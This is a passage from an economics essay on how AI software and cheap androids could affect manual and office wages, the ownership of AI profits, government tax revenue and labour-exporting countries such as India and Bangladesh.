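More cognitive work raises output, Y, while the amount of manual work, P, stays the same, so the manual wage rises. The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase in cognitive work when it starts with 35 percent of income. Pay for each kind of work starts at 1.

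| σ | Manual wage | Pay for an hour of mental work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 2.13 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.56 |

The manual wage roughly doubles in every row, even though growth varies enormously with σ. Pay for mental work that programs can also do falls in every row, almost to zero when σ is low.

Office workers would then look for manual work, which might bring manual wages back down. If half of them moved, as Epoch AI assumes, the manual wage in the equation at a σ of 0.5 would fall only from 2.13 to 2.07, because with so much thinking available, each extra manual worker adds almost as much as the one before. But the equation leaves out vans, tools and land. If these earn a third of income and their supply is fixed, sharing them among more workers would cut the manual wage by about another 7 percent.

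The equation also treats all manual work as a single job. A redundant accountant could start stacking shelves next week but would need years of training to become an electrician. Newcomers would therefore hold down wages in unskilled jobs first, and licensed tradespeople would stay scarce for longer. Software could weaken that protection by talking beginners through skilled work, much as it already manages shop staff. Manual workers could also lose customers, because people who lose office jobs would probably spend less on work such as kitchen renovations. Once there were enough androids at $2 an hour, few employers would pay a person much more than that for the same work.

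Pay in the building trades is already rising in parts of the United States, but for the simpler reason that AI companies need people to build data centres. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in states where this construction is booming, pay for skilled tradespeople is growing faster than in homebuilding. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that the shortage of construction workers is also raising costs for homes and businesses.

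In Abilene, Texas, electricians are moving to data center sites that pay at least three times as much, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). A Chinese newspaper report, 金融时报's *高薪抢工，美国数据中心建设告急* (2026), attributes that estimate to a single electrician and adds that one electrical company lost 42 electricians in a day. Builders say they need 349,000 more workers in 2026, but that figure covers all American construction, and most of the need comes from retirements. About a fifth of the country's electricians are over 55.

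These pay rises are weak evidence for the equation. They come from a building boom, not from software that makes each electrician more productive, and they could disappear when the boom ends. Training more skilled tradespeople could also shrink them. Meta plans to spend $115 million on such training this year, and Google has promised $50 million.

### Who would own the machines

If manual wages rose, a great many people would gain, but the profits from software might go to very few. Tyler expected the companies that make the machines to take much of the new wealth. Tyler also worried that the company behind the first superintelligent machine would grow until competition authorities stopped it, then expand into other markets until it reached the limits there too. After that, much would depend on the intentions of the machine's makers.

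So far there are several such companies. Carollo and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI among the few that dominate AI model development in the United States. Competition between them keeps prices down, but it might not stop the sideways expansion that Tyler described. Authorities can act against a company that dominates one market, but a company that used the same program to take a tenth of each of twenty markets might not break any rule.

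Open-weight models also limit what the leading companies can charge. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. If a free model does a job nearly as well as a paid one, customers won't pay much more for the paid one than it costs to run the free one.

Few Americans use open models yet. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI used an open model, and the share of businesses was similarly low in another dataset. But open models have recently gained a lot of ground on services that let programmers switch easily between models. These programmers are heavy users of AI, so other customers may follow. Even if they do, open weights would not spread the ownership of chips, and when chips are scarce, much of the profit goes to their owners.

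Robots might have more owners than data centres, because people can buy them one at a time, like cars. An electrician who could never afford a data centre might buy a $20,000 android and keep what it earned. But *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) imagines a wealthy businesswoman who buys a fleet of humanoids while people without capital have to rent theirs. *The Robot Economy* (Arduengo and Sentis, 2018) listed several companies that already offered cleaning, security, delivery or warehouse robots as a service.

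Owning an android would not guarantee anyone a lasting income. While androids were scarce, a mature one competing with $30-an-hour workers could earn its owner about $127,000 a year after costs. Once anybody could buy one, competition would push the price of its work towards the $2 an hour it costs, and the owner would make little more than the interest on $20,000. The first buyers, mostly people who already had money, would gain most. The maker might also charge a monthly fee for the software, which would let it keep much of the profit however many people owned the bodies.

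### What governments could tax

Many governments depend heavily on taxing wages, so they would lose revenue just as more people needed support. Tyler expected them to tax the machine companies instead, and the companies to look for tax havens and lobby for lower rates. In *Machine takeover critics* (2009), he added that people who controlled robot workforces would move to countries that did not tax them heavily.

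That threat is more credible for software than for most robots. A robot that cleans hotel rooms in Lyon has to be in Lyon, where an inspector can count it and tax it like a van. A program that drafts contracts for a law firm in Lyon can run on servers in Norway and belong to a company in Ireland. The servers are also easy to find because they fill large buildings, but only Norway can tax those buildings.

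France's revenue loss would depend largely on the program's price. Suppose the law firm replaces an employee who cost $60,000 a year and on whom the government collected $15,000 in tax. If the foreign program costs $6,000, the firm saves $54,000, and a 25 percent tax on the extra profit brings in $13,500, nearly as much as before. But if the program's owner has no competitors and charges $50,000, the firm's extra profit is only $10,000, and the tax on it is $2,500. Competition between AI companies would therefore help governments as well as customers. If law firms also competed by cutting their fees, their clients would keep most of the savings, and the government would have to rely more on taxes on spending.

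A tax on robots would need a definition of a robot, and robots are hard to define. Acemoglu and Restrepo used figures from the International Federation of Robotics, which counts as robots only machines that people can reprogram for several tasks. Looms, elevators and machines built for a single industrial job don't count. A tax that used this definition would encourage factories to buy single-purpose machines, which can replace workers just as well. A robot tax would also work better for hotels than for shirt factories, because a shirt factory can move abroad and ship its goods back.

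### Countries that sell cheap labour

Countries that sell cheap labour to the rest of the world could lose from both kinds of machine, but in different industries. Software competes first with exports of office work. India is the main offshore centre for programming. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that companies moved hiring there after adopting Copilot, although AI could in principle have helped India by making distant teams easier to work with. Hiring seems to have slowed slightly more in India than at headquarters, but they do not treat the difference as firm.

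Cheap robots would threaten manufacturing instead. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, argue that clothing factories are in Bangladesh mainly because soft cloth has to be handled by people, and labor is cheap there. If robots could handle cloth, companies could put factories close to their customers, or in dry, sunny places that suit machines better than people.

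Fang and colleagues expect this change to be sudden, partly because a production line needs every station to work. If a line has 50 stations and each works 99 percent of the time, the chance that all of them work is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, so people have to stand by. At 99.99 percent per station, the chance is 99.5 percent, and somebody could supervise the line from another country. Similarly, a factory that has automated 70 percent of its tasks still needs workers nearby for the rest, along with break rooms and parking. This is a theory without data from real factories, and Fang and both colleagues work for a robotics company.

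The argument also depends on robots becoming very cheap. An android that costs $2 an hour would undercut a worker who costs $30, but not a sewing-machine operator who costs $1. A company would move its shirt production home only if it saved enough on shipping, tariffs and delays to cover the difference, or if robots became cheaper still. A factory owner in Bangladesh could also buy the robots and stay. The country would then keep the factory, but the people who sew there would still lose their jobs.
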